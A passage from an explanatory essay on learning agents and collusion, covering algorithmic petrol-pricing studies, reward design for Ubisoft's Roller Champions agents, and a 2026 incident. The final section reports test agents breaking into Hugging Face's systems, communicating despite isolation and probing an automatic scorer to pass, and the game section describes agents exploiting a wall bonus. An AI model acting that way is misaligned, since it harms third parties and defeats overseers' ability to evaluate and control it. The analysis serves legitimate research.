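The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software, or when, so they inferred it from the prices. They looked for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes, in features of a station's pricing that suggest automation. For example, a station that had always changed its prices a few times a day might suddenly start changing them far more often. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available, as we would expect if they marked its adoption. The method may still have missed some adopters and wrongly counted some stations that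 had only changed their pricing policy.

Stations choose whether to adopt the software, so comparing adopters with other stations is not enough. A manager who expects a nearby competitor to close might invest in software and also earn higher margins once the competitor has gone. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption at the level of a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A head office introducing software across its network is less likely to be reacting to conditions at one station. The comparison could still be misleading if the same head offices made other changes that raised margins.

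The effect depended on the competition:

| Situation | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| A station with no local competitor adopts | No increase |
| One of two competing stations adopts | No change |
| Both competing stations adopt | Increase of 28% |

The 28% figure, from an early version of the study by Assad and colleagues, is the increase in the margin, not the price at the pump. A station that had been earning 8 cents a litre, for example, would then earn about 10 cents. Deng and colleagues put the average increase at about 9% across all adopting stations, including those where margins did not change.

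The differences between these situations make some explanations less likely. If the software had raised margins by forecasting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. If it had helped a station outsmart its rival, margins should have changed when only one of the two adopted it. Margins rose only where both stations adopted it, which suggests that the software changed how they competed. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, wrote in a separate article that adoption may have softened competition.

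Margins also rose gradually, over about two years, as they might if the programs were learning to cooperate. But Frick notes that people who set petrol prices can take about as long to learn to coordinate. The slow rise could therefore have come from employees who watched the results and adjusted the software, or from programs that needed no training. *Learning to Charge More* cites theoretical work by Brown and MacKay in which simple pricing rules raise prices without reinforcement learning.

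The study cannot settle this because nobody outside the firms knows what the software was designed to do. It might have maximised the profit of one station or of a whole chain, aimed for a certain margin, or followed rules such as matching the nearest competitor's price. These are different specified objectives, but any of them could have led to similar prices. Even if the software learned from rewards, the prices would not show whether it had learned to punish undercutting or had never learned that undercutting was profitable.

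To answer these questions, someone would need access to the programs. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities and courts could demand software suspected of collusion and test it in a simulated copy of the market. They could then force one program to cut its price and see how the other responded. An investigator could also give a program a new competitor, or none, to see which parts of its behaviour depended on the original one.

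### A sports game with an adjustable rivalry

Developers of commercial games do know the reward, because they write it themselves. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) describes agents that the games company Ubisoft trained while developing a sports game. Two teams of three skate around an oval arena, and a team has to carry the ball past a series of checkpoints in order before it can score. Extra laps make the goal worth more points, but the team risks losing the ball and all its progress.

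A team received a small reward for each checkpoint, starting at 0.05, and 2 for every point scored. All its members received the same reward. Whenever one team earned something, the other received a penalty equal to that reward times a number that the developers called the penalty multiplier. This is the rivalrous rule from the apple grid, applied to teams, and the multiplier is λ. The developers tried three values:

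| Penalty multiplier | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| 0 | They soon learned to score goals worth several points but took longer to learn to defend well |
| 0.5 | They often tried for goals worth several points and also defended well |
| 1 (zero-sum) | They played cautiously, concentrated on defence and never tried for goals worth several points |

The penalty depended only on what the other team gained, but it also changed how much risk a team took when it had the ball. Suppose a team can score one point now, for a reward of 2, or skate another lap. Skating on gives it a 65% chance of scoring two points and a 35% chance of losing the ball to opponents who then score one. Without a penalty, the extra lap has an expected reward of 0.65 × 4 = 2.6, which is better than 2. With a penalty multiplier of 0.5, the expected reward falls to 2.25, so the team should still skate on. With a multiplier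 of 1, it falls to 1.9, and the team does better to score at once.

When teams in the sports game were not penalized for their opponents' gains, the developers found self-play useful for preventing the two teams from collaborating. Like sellers rewarded only for their own profit, such teams lose nothing directly when their opponents gain, so they may not compete even though the rules describe them as opponents.

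The developers also wanted the agents to skate along the walls, so they gave the player carrying the ball a bonus that increased with its height on the wall, up to 0.003. The agents learned to collect the bonus and stopped playing the game. If the bonus was available at every step, 17 steps at the top of the wall would have earned more than a checkpoint reward of 0.05, and 667 steps would have earned slightly more than scoring a point. Agents that still rarely scored could also earn reward much more easily on the wall. The bonus was not potential-based, since an agent lost nothing when it came down from the wall, so it was not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

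A bonus for passing the ball failed in a similar way. After the developers removed both bonuses, the agents still learned to pass and to skate on the walls. They used the walls to avoid opponents and passed to teammates waiting near the next checkpoint. As in simulated football, these skills helped a team score, so the agents did not need separate rewards to learn them.

In an early version of the game, players who skated close behind others gained extra speed, and the agents on each team stayed together throughout the match. After the developers weakened this bonus, agents trained on later versions spread out around the arena and seldom skated together. Other parts of the game had also changed, but the result is what we would expect if the agents had stayed together instrumentally, to gain speed, rather than because they had learned to value company.

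Ubisoft was trying to make an enjoyable game, not to test a theory. Iskander and colleagues do not report how many times they trained agents with each multiplier, so some differences may have come from chance. They sometimes preferred agents with 30–40 million steps of training to stronger agents with 60 million, because the stronger ones were more predictable. Players' enjoyment therefore influenced which agents the developers chose, although it was not part of the reward.

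The agents also could not see the score or the time remaining. The developers left these out so they could use the same agents in several versions of the game. The test suggested for the Capture the Flag agents, observing what they do once victory is certain, would therefore not work here.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their ability to find and use security flaws. They were assigned to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof, but some of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated shared information in more than 70,000 messages and files. METR found that the agents seemed to have attacked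 mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. Both accounts suggest that the agents were trying to pass the test by unintended means, but reward hacking alone doesn't show what goal they had learned. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating and unauthorised communication, so the agents may have been repeating habits from training, though they could also have been seeking a high score. Sharing information doesn't show that the agents cared about each other's success, because a general way to satisfy the scorer would have helped them all. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, but at least some of these believed they had already ruined their own chances of passing. Researchers could test whether the score mattered to the agents by giving them impossible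 tasks in a secure environment and credibly telling half of them that nobody would score the result.
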